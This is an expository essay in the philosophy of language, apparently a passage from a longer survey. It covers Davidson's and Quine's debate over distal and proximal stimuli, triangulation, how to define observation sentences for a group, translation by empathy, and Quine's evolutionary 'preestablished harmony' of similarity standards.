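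"Usual" should not mean "most frequent," though. Suppose the man at the window moves to a desert city where it rains twice a year and a gardener waters the lawn outside every morning. If the man keeps mistaking this for rain, the hose will cause nearly all his remarks about rain. He still means rain by them, and he takes them back when he steps outside and finds the street dry. So a distal theorist has to consider how a speaker learned the sentence, or what he says after a closer look. Davidson mentions the closer look in "Externalisms," where he writes that people who understand the difference between being right and following the crowd are willing to change their minds because the change fits better with further observations.

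| Case | Distal theory, by the cause each time | Distal theory, by usual causes | Proximal theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hose outside the window | Means watering, and is right | Means rain, and is wrong | Meaning unchanged; wrong if the sentence is about rain |
| First day in the glasses | Means green, and is right | Means red, and is wrong | Means red, and is wrong |
| Many years in the glasses without relearning | Means green, and is right | Perhaps means green by now | Means red, and is wrong |

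Bergström's two cases therefore count heavily against the first kind of distal theory but hardly at all against the second. A distal theory of usual causes and a proximal theory may differ on the case in the last row, but that case is strange. The man's neighbors would correct him every day, and he would probably do what the woman with the goggles did.

### What makes two causes the same kind

A usual cause is a cause of a certain kind, which brings back the problem of repetition: what makes today's rain the same kind of event as yesterday's? If the answer is that people respond to both with the same words, the theory is circular, as Bergström also points out. Two responses count as the same here only if their words mean the same, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

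Davidson worried about this too. Any set of causes has endless properties in common, he writes in "Externalisms", so we have to look for some sign that the creature has grouped them together. That sign can only be in its reactions, which raises the question of which reactions are alike. For example, fake cows resemble cows closely enough for people to say "cow" when they see one, and there would be nothing wrong with a concept that covered both. Applying the concept to a fake cow is a mistake for someone who has the concept of a cow, but not for someone who has the broader concept. We cannot tell which concept a person has just from the fact that they say "cow" to both.

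Davidson accepted as a brute fact that people respond alike to some things. They pull away from great heat, for example, and smile when someone smiles at them. But he denied that this explains error. The sunflowers in a field also respond alike when they turn toward the sun, but none of them is following a rule that it could break.

### From the nerve endings to the big bang

A distal theorist also has to choose a place along the causal chain. Tyler Burge had proposed that the "normal" cause of a perceptual belief determines its content. Davidson agreed with the general idea but objected that the normal cause could be anything from the stimulation of nerve endings to the big bang. He made the same point in "Epistemology Externalized," where he says that the typical causes of thoughts about cows include events from before cows existed and events closer to the thinker than any cow (quoted in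 Ludwig 2011, *Triangulation Triangulated*).

In "The Second Person," an essay in the same collection, Davidson considers a dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings. Psychologists say the dog is responding to the bell. But it would also salivate if the air near its ears vibrated in the right way without a bell, or if something else activated the right nerve endings. Davidson concedes that if we have to choose, the proximal cause seems to have the best claim to be the stimulus, because the farther away an event is, the more likely something is to break the causal chain. Quine had made a very similar argument with his counterfeit rabbit.

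Davidson then asks why it still seems so natural to say "the bell." He answers that it is natural to us, because we notice bells ringing and group those events together without effort. We can't easily observe the vibrations on their way to the dog, and if we could, we might be unable to say what made them alike except that bells produce them.

Bergström considers two ways to turn this into a rule. If the distal stimulus is by definition whatever the sentence is about, then we must already know what the sentence is about to identify the stimulus, and the causal chain doesn't help us find out. A more plausible rule picks the nearest event in the chain that is publicly observable and salient, meaning it stands out to the people present. Bergström quotes Davidson as saying that the choice depends on "what is salient for speakers and their interpreters." This rule selects the rabbit rather than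 its parents or the light at anyone's eye. It works less well for one of Davidson's own examples of a distal cause, a spasm in the stomach, which nobody else can observe.

### Two lionesses and a gazelle

Davidson's fuller answer is triangulation. He had first suggested that the content of an observation sentence is its "common cause," meaning the cause common to one speaker's various utterances. In a note in "Externalisms," Davidson reports that Quine asked him in conversation which causes he was gathering together, and says that he had not yet seen how much other people matter.

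The essay builds up the idea with lions.

1. A person watches a lioness stalk a gazelle. When the gazelle changes course, so does she. The observer says that she is responding to the gazelle, but he picks out the gazelle because it catches his own attention.
2. A second lioness joins the hunt. The observer now groups the responses of the two animals at the same times and places, and looks for something that causes both. The gazelle does, while the light at either animal's eye affects only that animal. The two responses need not be alike. One creature may run where another cowers, provided that each responds much as it did before.
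3. Now and then one lioness responds and the other does not. The observer can call this an error, but so far only he is in a position to do so. The lionesses have merely behaved differently.
4. The lionesses cooperate to corner the gazelle. Each watches the other as well as the gazelle, and connects the other's movements with the gazelle's. When the other's response does not fit, she is now in a position to notice.

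The same triangle forms when a child learns a word. In "The Second Person" Davidson identifies three groupings: the child finds tables similar, we find tables similar, and we find the child's utterances of "table" similar. As Ludwig quotes him, the stimulus is where the line from the child to the table meets the line from us to the table. Two people looking at a cow share the cow, but not their retinal stimulations or even the photons that reach them. Davidson thought that nothing in the behavior of one creature alone, however complex, could show that it was responding to events at a distance rather than to events on its skin.

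Triangulation also bears on the problem of repetition. One animal groups together the other's responses to cows, so today's cow and yesterday's are alike to a creature and not just in a philosopher's theory. Davidson says that this moves similarity "into the realm of animal interests, where it surely belongs." Triangulation also partly answers Bergström's charge of circularity, since we can group responses such as running and cowering without knowing what any word means. Davidson does concede to Bergström that our responses are part of what makes two showers the same kind of event, but these are the responses of several creatures to weather they can all observe.

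### Causal trees

James quotes Dagfinn Føllesdal's account of triangulation, in which an expression relates to the "last common cause" in the two chains that lead to the sense organs of teacher and learner. Føllesdal admitted, however, that he was uneasy when philosophers speak as if causality could single out objects. The reason, according to Pearson, is that the causes of each person's perception are less like a chain than a tree with many branches, and two people's trees cross at many points.

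Ludwig illustrates the difficulty with two people watching the television news who exclaim at the same moment. The light from the screen, the signal, the events in the studio and the events the program reports are all common causes of what they say. Observing the viewers over many nights does not help, because the whole series of causes repeats each time. Choosing the last common cause would give the screen, though the viewers may be talking about an election. If they were in separate houses, the last common cause would be somewhere in the broadcaster's equipment. Ludwig adds that the example is unusually clear but the problem is general, because nearly everything in an event's past contributes to it in some way, and one can trace many different causal lines back through that past.

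Ludwig thinks that Davidson cannot use salience to choose among the causes, although it seems the obvious way because viewers attend to the election and hardly notice the screen. Davidson wanted to show how an interpreter could work out what a speaker thinks and means from facts that mention no thoughts or meanings, and what stands out to the interpreter is a fact about the interpreter's own mind. An interpreter who relies on salience also assumes that the same things stand out to the speaker. There is plenty of evidence that they do for human beings, but a creature that sensed magnetic fields might divide up its surroundings quite differently.

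Ludwig's objection is strong if triangulation is meant to explain thought by causes alone. It is weaker against the more modest use of triangulation in translation, where a linguist and a speaker have similar bodies and interests and share the same surroundings. Davidson acknowledged that he relied on such similarity, writing in "Externalisms" that we "could not learn from creatures very unlike ourselves."

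The triangle does not show who is right, either. Two neighbors might look out of the same window, see the water from the hose, and both say "It's raining." The hose is the common cause of what they say, and since they agree, nothing between them suggests a mistake. Davidson writes that he aimed to make sense of there being a norm, not to identify it. To say that both neighbors are wrong, he has to go back to what usually prompts the sentence, both from them and from the people who taught them.

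### Dreben's demand and Davidson's reply

The transcript that Pearson studied shows that Dreben had Quine's work in mind as the standard when he asked Davidson at Stanford for a physical account of the causal relation. Quine had defined stimulus meaning explicitly and used it to define observation sentences. Dreben told Davidson that he did not seem interested in giving "clean explications of almost any of the notions that you used." Dreben granted, "for the moment," that serious science uses the notion of cause.

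Physics can easily supply part of what Dreben wanted, an adequate account of how light gets from a book to two people's eyes. But a complete physical description would include the lamp, the book, the air and both retinas, without identifying which of them the two people are talking about. Dreben's demand, if pursued far enough, therefore becomes Føllesdal's objection.

Føllesdal recalled that Davidson was "astonished and disappointed" when Quine did not accept triangulation. Quine thought it had a core of truth but concealed crucial problems.

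In his reply to Føllesdal, Davidson conceded that a purely causal theory of perception will not work, because to perceive something is already to have thoughts that can be true or false. But he insisted that triangulation reveals some of the necessary conditions for thought. In "Externalisms" he is equally clear that these conditions are not sufficient.

His example is an African bird that likes honey but cannot break into a hive. When it finds one, it flies over human honey hunters to show them the way, corrects them if they stray, and shares the honey once they have opened the hive. Bird, hunters and hive form a triangle, but Davidson sees no reason to credit the bird with beliefs or intentions, since nothing suggests that it understands that a belief can be false. His answer is that the triangle still lacks language, but he calls this answer unhelpful because anyone who has language already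 has thought.

James concludes that, on the most consistent reading of Davidson, a triangle without language makes objects available for creatures to talk about once they can talk, but does not yet single one out. If so, triangulation alone does not solve the problem of choosing among causes. It gives a good reason to exclude the private end of the causal chain, since no second creature responds to my retina, but much less reason to stop at the rabbit rather than go on to the rabbit's parents. Davidson still needs salience to justify stopping at the rabbit.

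### Robinson, Friday and the banana

Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, doubts that triangulation excludes even the private end of the causal chain. He imagines a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone all his life and says "banana" when he sees one. Davidson would say that nothing settles whether Robinson is responding to the banana or to patterns of stimulation. When Friday arrives, the same banana causes both men to respond, and an onlooker can see that it is the common cause. But if Robinson says "Friday and I are responding to a common cause," the words "common cause" need interpreting as much as "banana" does.

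Montminy offers an interpretation on which "banana" refers to stimulations that originate from bananas, where a stimulation is a pattern of light or the like that could affect a sense organ. "Ripe" then refers to stimulations from ripe things, and so on through the language. Every sentence is true in the same circumstances as before, so no amount of triangulation could rule the interpretation out. Montminy thinks this does no harm, since it is one more case of the indeterminacy that lets us reinterpret "rabbit" as referring to rabbit complements.

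Montminy's interpretation helps the proximal side less than it first appears to, because it cannot be stated without mentioning bananas. Light from a wax banana, however perfect the copy, does not originate from a banana. Montminy also considers the simpler proposal that "banana" refers to whatever stimulations prompt Robinson to say it, but he notes that Robinson would then always be right. An interpretation that allows Robinson to make mistakes has to mention bananas.

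### Finding out alone

Davidson thought that a second creature was necessary for error as well as for locating the cause. James quotes him as saying that occasions when members of a group react differently provide "the entering wedge" for a sense of an independent reality. One such occasion is when the linguist sees the rabbit behind the tree and the speaker does not, and each can notice that the other responds differently to what is there.

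Yet people also seem to discover mistakes on their own. In Ludwig's example, someone thinks they see a man standing on a hillside, walks toward him for two minutes and finds only a small withered tree. In Montminy's, Robinson throws stones into a pond, where they always sink, until one day the pond is frozen and a stone bounces. Both argue that one person at two times can supply the contrast that Davidson thought required two people.

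Davidson could answer that these examples begin with someone who already has beliefs about men, trees and ponds. A creature without beliefs would respond in one way and then in another, and neither response would be wrong. That is a fair point about how the idea of error first arises, but it does not show that only a second creature could introduce it. Davidson himself said that we probably cannot tell how the room for error gets filled. Once a person has the idea, he can often correct himself without help. The man at the window can open the door, see the hose and take back what he said about the rain.

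## Two speakers with different nerves: Quine's revisions up to Pursuit of Truth

In *Word and Object*, Quine had made translation depend on a match between two speakers' stimulations. But two people, unlike one person comparing his own observations, share no receptors. As Quine recognized in his 1965 lecture "Propositional Objects," this requires receptor homology, a match between the two people's nerve endings. He gave two reasons for not relying on it. Complete homology is implausible, because people's bodies differ in detail, and homology "surely ought not to matter," as Vilardo quotes him. The second reason is stronger, since it would hold even if people's bodies were exactly alike. An identical twin who lost a patch of retina would not begin to mean something different by "rabbit."

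The six-receptor examples so far assumed homology by numbering both people's receptors alike. A more realistic example would label them separately, with six for the linguist, L1 to L6, and seven for the native speaker, N1 to N7. A rabbit fires {L1, L2, L5} in the linguist and {N2, N3, N6, N7} in the native speaker. These sets share no members and differ in size. The stimulus meaning of "Rabbit" for the linguist contains only L's, and that of "Gavagai" for the native speaker contains only N's, so the two can never be the same.

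### A definition for one speaker at a time

The difficulty affected Quine's theory of evidence as well as translation. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine recalls that he had originally defined an observation sentence as, roughly, one whose stimulus meaning was much the same for everyone in the community. Without homology between speakers' nerve endings, this definition made no sense, and Quine needed observation sentences to connect theories with the senses.

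In 1981 Quine defined "observation sentence" for a single speaker. A sentence is observational for her if, whenever she assents to it on one occasion, she will also assent on any other occasion when the same total set of her receptors fires, and likewise for dissent. "It's raining" passes this test, but "He's a bachelor" fails because she might say yes on seeing a man's face in May and no on receiving exactly the same stimulation in July, after attending his wedding in June. The definition compares the speaker only with herself, so it does not require homology between different speakers' receptors.

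Taken literally, the condition is too easy to meet, because exactly the same set of receptors may never fire twice in a speaker's lifetime. Quine counted every outward-facing receptor, including those that register a breeze on the neck or the hum of a refrigerator. The definition therefore has to be about what the speaker would say if the same set did fire again. In *Pursuit of Truth* Quine added that the stimulations that prompt her to assent to a sentence can differ wildly in the firings that don't affect her answer. They only have to be alike in the firings that do, and alike by her own standards, as her responses show.

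Quine then counted a sentence as observational for a community if it was observational for each member. He thought this let him study scientific method without comparing different people's stimulations. He left the comparison to the study of translation, where, he wrote later, "it continued to rankle."

### Four days at Stanford

In February 1986, Føllesdal proposed that three or four people who knew Quine's philosophy very well meet with him at Stanford to discuss it. According to Pearson, Quine agreed, but replied that he could hardly picture them settling one problem after another for four days, and that it would be "a historic occasion" if they did. He met Davidson, Dreben and Føllesdal there from July 14 to 17, and about 250 pages of the transcript survive among his papers.

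Dreben thought that Davidson had found a real problem. Observation sentences have to be public, and people do not share stimulations, so Quine must have been assuming that different people find the same things similar. Davidson avoided the problem by starting from an event that both people perceive, but Dreben thought this built the similarity into the idea of a shared event. At another point, while trying to formulate solipsism in Quine's terms, Dreben remarked that Quine had analyzed observation by means of observation sentences, "on the surface a public notion," but that scientific inquiry might yet show it to be a private one.

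Quine later wrote that the meeting had rid him of any remaining belief in shared stimulus meanings, but had left him "unrelieved of my own discomfort over our shared reference *in distans*," that is, to things at a distance. So Davidson had persuaded him to stop comparing two speakers by their stimulus meanings, but not to compare them by their shared reference to distant things instead.

### The fisherman's nibble

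At the St. Louis conference on Quine's philosophy in April 1988, Bergström found a fault in the 1981 approach. Each member of a group might use a sentence with perfect consistency without all of them assenting to it in the same situations. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine calls it odd that he had overlooked this. In a 1974 lecture he had already remarked, in effect, that the fisherman's sentence "I just felt a nibble" is observational for each individual but not for the group.

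Suppose Ann and Ben are fishing from the same boat, and a fish tugs at Ann's line. Ann assents to "I just felt a nibble," and Ben, whose line is slack, dissents. Each would give the same answer again if the same receptors fired again, so the sentence is observational for both, and therefore for the group, under the 1981 definition. Yet they cannot use it to check a theory together, because they give opposite answers on the same occasion and both are right.

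The problem also arises without the word "I". If Ann said "Rabbit" only for rabbits and Ben said it only for warthogs, each would use it consistently, and "Rabbit" would count as observational for the pair even though they would disagree every time either animal appeared.

Quine published his correction in 1990, in the printed version of his St. Louis lecture "Three Indeterminacies" and in *Pursuit of Truth*. He kept the 1981 definition for the single speaker, but he now counted a sentence as observational for a group if it is observational for each member and all of them would agree in assenting to it or dissenting from it on witnessing the occasion.

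| Sentence | Is each speaker consistent? | Do witnesses agree? | Observational for the group in 1981? | Observational for the group in 1990? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's raining" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I just felt a nibble" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "He's a bachelor" | No | Not always | No | No |

The new condition does not refer to nerves, but it requires a way to tell who has witnessed the occasion. Two people can stand on the same hillside while a tree hides the rabbit from one of them. Quine wrote that we decide whether someone has witnessed the occasion "by projecting ourselves into the witness's position."

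### Translation by empathy

Quine explained what he meant by this in two short sections of *Pursuit of Truth*, "Stimulation again" and "To each his own." He begins with the old view, on which translating an observation sentence seems to require that both parties receive the same stimulation. Asking only for similar stimulations would not help, he says, because that still assumes an approximate homology. He then says that "we can simply do without" likeness of stimulation between people. "Rabbit" has its stimulus meaning for the linguist, "Gavagai" has its own for the native speaker, and nobody needs to compare the two meanings. The sentences are linked by how people use them in communicating.

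The linguist now works as follows:

1. A native speaker says "Gavagai." The linguist notices where the speaker is standing and which way he is facing, and realizes that from there he himself might have said "Rabbit."
2. On later occasions that would have prompted him to say "Rabbit," the linguist says "Gavagai" and watches whether native speakers approve.
3. If they do, he adopts "Rabbit" as his translation, and he keeps it for as long as it helps conversations go smoothly.

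Quine used the word "empathy" for the ability the linguist uses in the first step. Parents use it too. When a child says "Milk," a parent judges whether the word fits by noticing which way the child is turned and how things would look from there. Quine thought people have "an uncanny knack" for this, even though they may know nothing about optics or physiology. He compared it to the ability to recognize a face that one could not draw or describe.

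Empathy easily handles Føllesdal's objection about the tree. A linguist who imagines standing where the speaker stands realizes that the trunk is in the way, so he does not count the speaker's "no" against translating "Gavagai" as "Rabbit." Empathy also gives the right translation in Davidson's warthog case, provided that the linguist imagines the speaker's position and not the speaker's nerve firings. From that position, with his own eyes, he would have said "Warthog," so he translates "Gavagai" that way. If he somehow imagined having the speaker's stimulation, he would think of a rabbit and mistranslate. Davidson's Martians are harder to deal with, because no human being knows what a field is like by sonar. The linguist could still guess which animals were within range of their sonar and test his guesses on the Martians.

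To translate beyond observation sentences, the linguist also has to imagine what the speakers are likely to believe. He avoids translations that have them asserting obvious falsehoods, but also avoids giving them a grammar so complicated that their children could hardly have learned it. If people look bewildered or give irrelevant replies, he suspects a mistake in his translation manual, though he may wonder how far back in the conversation he went wrong.

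In 1960 Quine compared people who speak the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephant shapes but with different twigs inside. The twigs stood for connections inside the nervous system. In *Pursuit of Truth* he allowed the receptors at the surface to differ just as freely. He described people as "dissimilar machines similarly programmed," and wrote that language, not stimulation, "is where intersubjectivity sets in."

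Stimulus meaning can still be used to define synonymy for a single speaker. Two observation sentences are stimulus-synonymous for her if they have the same stimulus meaning for her, and stimulus-synonymous for a community if they are so for every member. Quine noted that the community definition works between languages only if the community is bilingual. He therefore came close to Bergström's suggestion that the linguist should learn the foreign language and then compare the two sentences in his own case. Callaway (1991), in *W.V. Quine and the Pursuit of Truth*, observes that the change separates stimulus meaning's role in evidence from its role in translation.

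### The cost of doing without shared stimulations

In *Word and Object*, a translation of an observation sentence such as "Gavagai" could be objectively right if it preserved the stimulus meaning, even though rival manuals might differ greatly on other sentences. Quine admits in *Pursuit of Truth* that without shared stimulus meanings this "distinctive factuality is blurred." Rival manuals will still agree more firmly on observation sentences than on any others. But one manual can only be better or worse than another, and only the fluency of conversation and the effectiveness of negotiation between people using a manual are "utterly factual."

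Suppose one linguist translates "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" and another as "Hare," and both get along equally well with the villagers. In 1960 Quine could have said that one translation was the closer match, even if nobody ever learned which. By 1990 he could say only that both translation manuals worked.

Fluency also leaves a translator a lot of freedom. In the 2011 paper, Pearson points out that if a native speaker keeps seeming to disagree with the translator, she can revise her manual instead of asking whether her own beliefs are wrong. Davidson questioned whether we can recognize fluency on its own. Quine had said that we might see creatures from outer space conversing fluently though we could find no way of mapping our objects onto parts of their sentences. Davidson asked how we would know that it was conversation. This is a good objection to relying on how talk looks or sounds from outside,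 but it has less force for a linguist who takes part, since he can ask for a rabbit, offer tobacco in exchange and see what he gets.

Quine had to accept this consequence because he gave up comparing two speakers by the stimulation of their receptors and refused to compare them by the situations in which they assent. The second comparison would have given him a fact about the two sentences that did not depend on anyone's receptors or on how well a whole translation manual worked.

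### Why not a shared situation?

At Stanford, Davidson had proposed to locate the stimulus at the nearest shared cause of the two speakers' behavior. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine replies that his interest is epistemological and that he wants to trace how the firing of receptors leads to scientific theories. An account that starts from a shared cause, such as a rabbit, leaves out the first part of what he wants to explain. This is a good reason to keep receptors in the theory of knowledge, but Quine could still have compared two speakers by the rabbit in front of them.

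Quine came close to admitting this. He wrote that his naturalism lets him refer freely to rabbits as well as nerve endings, so he could place the stimulus where Davidson does without assuming that the subject already thinks in terms of objects. This weakens the objection, which Kemp endorses, that Davidson takes for granted what needs explaining. Quine said that what put him off was "the vagueness of shared situations."

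Davidson needs situations because some observation sentences, like Kemp's example "It's dark," have no object. The shared cause would have to be the darkness, or the situation of its being dark. But it is hard to say where one situation ends and another begins. The darkness in a barn, for example, might be part of the darkness in the field outside or separate from it. In 1993 Quine added that situations "are of a piece with facts and propositions," which he also rejected.

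But Quine's own account uses such notions too. He says that observation sentences depend on the "concurrent publicly observable situation," and his definition of them for a group requires people to witness the same occasion. Kemp takes "occasions" in Quine's later work to be regions of space and time of a suitable size, which a physicist could accept. But then Davidson could also use them, and say that the lack of light in a certain region causes both people to say "It's dark."

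The tree example shows that a region does not settle who has witnessed what is in it. Quine appeals here to empathy, and Vilardo presents salience, or what stands out to people, as Davidson's response. Both rely on people being good at telling what others can perceive. Vagueness alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer Quine's view to Davidson's. Quine could fairly say that a linguist may use a vague idea that has no place in a scientific theory, but his definition of an observation sentence for a group is part of his theory.

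### Did Quine become a distal theorist?

Quine replied briefly to Davidson's warthog paper in 1990. According to Vilardo, he said that he had moved to a position intermediate between his old proximal view and Davidson's distal one, and that it met Davidson's objections. "Intermediate" is slightly misleading, because Quine had kept the stimulus at the nerves for the theory of evidence, rather than moving it to some point between the retina and the rabbit, and had let the linguist translate by what everyone can see.

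This meets the objection about the warthog, since the linguist now translates "Gavagai" correctly, but it does not answer the more general question of what gives a sentence its content. Robert Sinclair, whom Vilardo quotes, considers this Davidson's main worry and calls Quine's reply "surprisingly silent" about it. His explanation is that Davidson wanted an objective theory of meaning and thought one was possible, while Quine thought it was impossible. If Sinclair is right, Quine never had a distal theory of meaning, because by this time he had no theory of meaning of the kind Davidson wanted.

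Vilardo goes further and says that Quine remained an internalist to the end, more concerned with what happens inside the skin than outside it. She questions his claim to be "as distal" as Davidson, because in Quine's account the rabbit only causes the speaker's response, while in Davidson's it also determines what the sentence is about. Her reading fits Quine's theory of knowledge well but his account of translation less well, since the linguist ignores what happens inside anyone's skin.

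Davidson came to think that Quine's view was more distal than Quine recognized. In January 1998 he read "Quine's Externalism" at Boston University, with Quine in the chair. By externalism he meant that the physical state of a person's brain does not completely determine what the person believes and means. He argued that Quine's account of how people teach words committed Quine to this view. Quine held that all empirical meaning comes from learning words in the presence of things that others can observe too. In 1974 he had written that parent and child must both see red when the child learns "red," and that one of them must see that the other sees it. Davidson thought that this combined two forms of externalism, one about perception and one about society.

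A variation on the warthog case tests whether Davidson was right. Suppose that two men's brains and nerves are exactly alike, but one of the men has worn lenses since birth that make warthogs look like rabbits and rabbits look like warthogs. Both say "Gavagai" when their receptors fire in the same pattern. A linguist who follows *Pursuit of Truth* will translate the word as "Rabbit" for the man without lenses and as "Warthog" for the other, because those translations will make conversation go smoothly. The difference between the translations comes entirely from outside the two men's bodies, so Quine's method of translation gives the result that externalism predicts. But Quine would not have concluded that the rabbit or the warthog determines the word's real meaning, because he denied that there is anything more to a translation's being right than how well it works.

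The labels are also confusing because they are reversed when the subject is justification. Vilardo cites Bergström's observation that Quine is then the externalist, since he counts the triggering of receptors as a source of evidence outside a person's beliefs, while Davidson finds all the evidence among those beliefs.

In a 1999 reply that Pearson quotes, Davidson wrote that his and Quine's views on the role of stimulation in translation "have converged." But he did not see how to reconcile Quine's theory of knowledge with his own account of meaning. He called that theory "resolutely individualistic," because it allows, in principle, that a person could come to understand the world alone. Quine thought they still differed in little more than emphasis. According to Pearson, the gap looked so much smaller to Quine because he could accept much of what Davidson said about interpretation as an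 account of the later, social stages of a process that begins at the nerve endings. Davidson thought that nothing before those stages counted as knowledge, so he saw no need for the earlier part of Quine's account.

### Does empathy bring back the mind?

Pearson reports that Gary Ebbs, in a review of *Pursuit of Truth*, objected that Quine had adulterated his naturalism with mentalism. Quine had spent decades trying to describe language without relying on unexplained facts about people's minds, and even in this book he says that linguists have no choice but to be behaviorists. At Stanford, Dreben had insisted that "assent" in Quine's theory meant only surface assent, a physical stand-in for the ordinary mental act. Linguists attribute surface assent to people from their sounds, expressions and posture. A linguist who imagines how a rabbit looks to somebody else seems to be doing something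 quite different.

In 1995 Quine wrote two drafts of a reply to Ebbs's review, both published after his death. In the first, *Preestablished Harmony (1995)* (Quine 2016), he calls the review "brilliant" but says that Ebbs seems to have missed one vital point, that natural selection has brought people's standards of perceptual similarity into harmony. He wrote the second, *Response to Gary Ebbs (1995)* (Quine 2015), after discussing the first with Dreben. In it he speaks of "vital points" in the plural and, as Pearson notes, deals directly with the charge of mentalism.

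Quine answered that empathy was nothing new. The linguist of *Word and Object* had always relied on what people said and where they were facing, and could not have used stimulus meaning, which the book introduces only on a later page. Quine also said that Ebbs understood the science to which naturalism appeals too narrowly. He meant "science" in the broad sense of the German *Wissenschaft*, which includes history and translation as well as physics. Finally, he said that the standards of similarity an empathetic translator uses can in principle be tested, one person at a time.

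These answers are good as far as translation goes. Callaway points out that *Pursuit of Truth* accepts everyday talk about minds as indispensable but advises against including it in scientific theory. A linguist can be good at guessing what other people see without making that skill part of a theory, just as a birdwatcher can recognize a hawk by its flight without being able to explain how.

But when Quine defined observation sentences for a group, he also used empathy to decide who counts as a witness, and he wrote that the agreement of witnesses is "what makes science objective." He could reply that a person's position and the direction of her gaze are physical facts, and that empathy is only a quick way of estimating them. That would remove most of the mentalism, at least in simple cases such as the speaker behind the tree.

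Ebbs's review also helped expose a different problem. Kemp notes that Quine never presented empathy as the solution to his difficulty with observation sentences, and did not return to it when he discussed the difficulty later. Empathy helps a linguist find out when another person will say "Gavagai," but it does not explain why two people with different receptors keep agreeing about new rabbits. In 1996 Quine wrote that a similarity between their receptors could have helped explain this agreement, "but that is out," and asked what did explain it.

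## Why private stimulations lead to public agreement: natural selection or the light at the skin

Quine argued in the 1990s that although people's receptors differ, natural selection has given them much the same sense of which things are alike, so two people who have learned "Rabbit" from a few rabbits will go on agreeing about new ones. Gary Kemp proposes instead to move the stimulus slightly outward, from the nerves to the light, sound and heat at the surface of the body, which two people can share.

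### How to test what seems alike to someone

Quine (1995), in *From Stimulus to Science*, distinguished two ways in which one person's stimulations can be similar. They are receptually similar to the extent that they consist of the same nerve endings firing in the same order, and perceptually similar to the extent that the person responds to them alike. A rectangle seen from two angles sets off rather different receptors, but people tend to respond to the two views alike.

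Nobody could learn anything without a tendency to find some episodes more similar than others. *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (2020) quotes Quine's argument that if all episodes were equally similar for someone, a rewarded response would attach equally to every later episode. A child praised for saying "Milk" at breakfast would be just as ready to say it on seeing a chair.

Quine's test for perceptual similarity, which Vilardo quotes, has three steps:

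1. The subject makes some move while receiving one stimulation, and the experimenter rewards it.
2. Later the experimenter produces a second stimulation, receptually somewhat like the first. Because of the reward, the subject makes the same move, but this time the experimenter penalizes it.
3. The experimenter produces a third stimulation, receptually in between the other two. If the subject makes the move again despite the recent penalty, the third stimulation is perceptually more similar to the first than to the second.

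Suppose a child has six receptors. A rabbit fires receptors {1, 2, 5}, she says "Rabbit," and her father smiles. Then a warthog fires {2, 4, 6}, she says "Rabbit" again, and he frowns. Next, a rabbit half hidden by ferns fires {2, 4, 5}. This set shares two receptors with each of the earlier sets, so counting shared receptors doesn't place it closer to either. If she says "Rabbit" this time, she herself has grouped it with the first rabbit's set.

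Her silence would be harder to interpret. She might have found the third stimulation more like the warthog stimulation, or the frown might have affected her more because it was more recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Willard Van Orman Quine* gives a version with two trained responses, one for each earlier kind of stimulation. The experimenter then sees which response the new stimulation evokes.

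If similarity is defined by a child's responses, explaining her responses by similarity may amount to saying that she responds alike because she responds alike. Quine can reply that how she groups stimulations when learning one response predicts how she will group them when learning others. If she groups the half-hidden rabbit with the first one when she is learning to say "Rabbit", she should also group them when she is learning to point at rabbits or chase them.

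### Harmony without interaction

The test measures similarity for one person at a time. Quine's preestablished harmony is, roughly, the claim that for most scenes *a*, *b* and *c* that two people witness together, *a* is more like *b* than like *c* for one of them if and only if it is for the other.

Finding out whether two people share standards of similarity never requires comparing their receptors. A rabbit may trigger receptors {L1, L2, L5} in the linguist and {N2, N3, N6, N7} in the native speaker. Each person's responses show which of their own earlier stimulations the new one resembles for them. If both group today's rabbit with yesterday's and not with the warthog, their standards agree in this case. Kemp (2017) explains in *Quine, Publicity, and Pre-Established Harmony* that Quine counted repeated results of this kind as evidence of shared standards.

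The name comes from Leibniz, who thought that God had arranged for separate substances to keep in step without acting on each other. Quine replaced God with natural selection. In "Progress on Two Fronts" (1996), which Kemp quotes at length, his argument runs as follows:

1. People, like other animals, expect stimulations that are similar for them to have similar sequels.
2. Expectations that come true help an animal to escape predators and catch prey.
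3. They come true more often if the animal's standards of similarity fit the way events around it go.
4. Natural selection has therefore favored innate standards that fit the environment fairly well.
5. People have inherited their innate standards from a shared pool of genes, so one person's standards are much like another's.

Quine wrote, "Harmony without interaction: that was the subtlety." He had long held part of this view. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he called the sense of similarity one of our "animal endowments" and presumed that natural selection produced it, so far as it fits the regularities of nature. In the 1990s he used the same idea to explain why people agree with one another.

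Quine thought the harmony was older than language. In *From Stimulus to Science* he describes apes that have one call for a leopard and another for an eagle. Each ape's stimulations are private, yet the calls work because scenes that are alike for the caller are usually alike for the others. The harmony also has to cover the calls themselves, since two people can agree about rain only if each hears the other's "Rain" today as the same word as yesterday's.

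In Quine's account, natural selection gives people standards of similarity that are enough alike to begin with, but interaction still plays some part in keeping them alike. He credits Wittgenstein with the observation that a person left alone might go on counting each new sensation as the same as the last while small differences added up. Such a person could drift from calling scarlet things red to calling orange things red. Quine thought that hearing other people use the word prevents this drift, and that the calls of a troop of apes likewise cancel out individual deviations.

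Quine's conclusion sounds much like Davidson's view. Because of the harmony, he wrote, "what the two observers agree on is the shared distal subject matter" and not their separate stimulations. He added that translators can "blithely rest with the distal stimulus, as indeed they can." When the linguist and the native speaker both assent, they agree that there is a rabbit, even though their nerves were stimulated differently.

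### What natural selection can explain

Kemp does not doubt that the harmony exists, but he questions what it achieves. Quine did not change his definition of an observation sentence, which requires witnesses to agree. The harmony means that people's standards do in fact coincide, so the definition will work in practice. Kemp says that, to put it provocatively, the agreement between two speakers is only apparent on this view, since they share nothing at the level of their nerves.

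This complaint is fair if harmony is meant to define agreement. In 1996, however, Quine had asked what accounts for agreement. In one of his drafts replying to Ebbs, he asked why a child who has once affirmed "Milk" in the right situation goes on using the word as the mother does. Saying only that their standards are in harmony would come close to restating that they use the word alike. The evolutionary argument adds a cause and, if it is correct, explains why mother and child extend the word to the same new cases.

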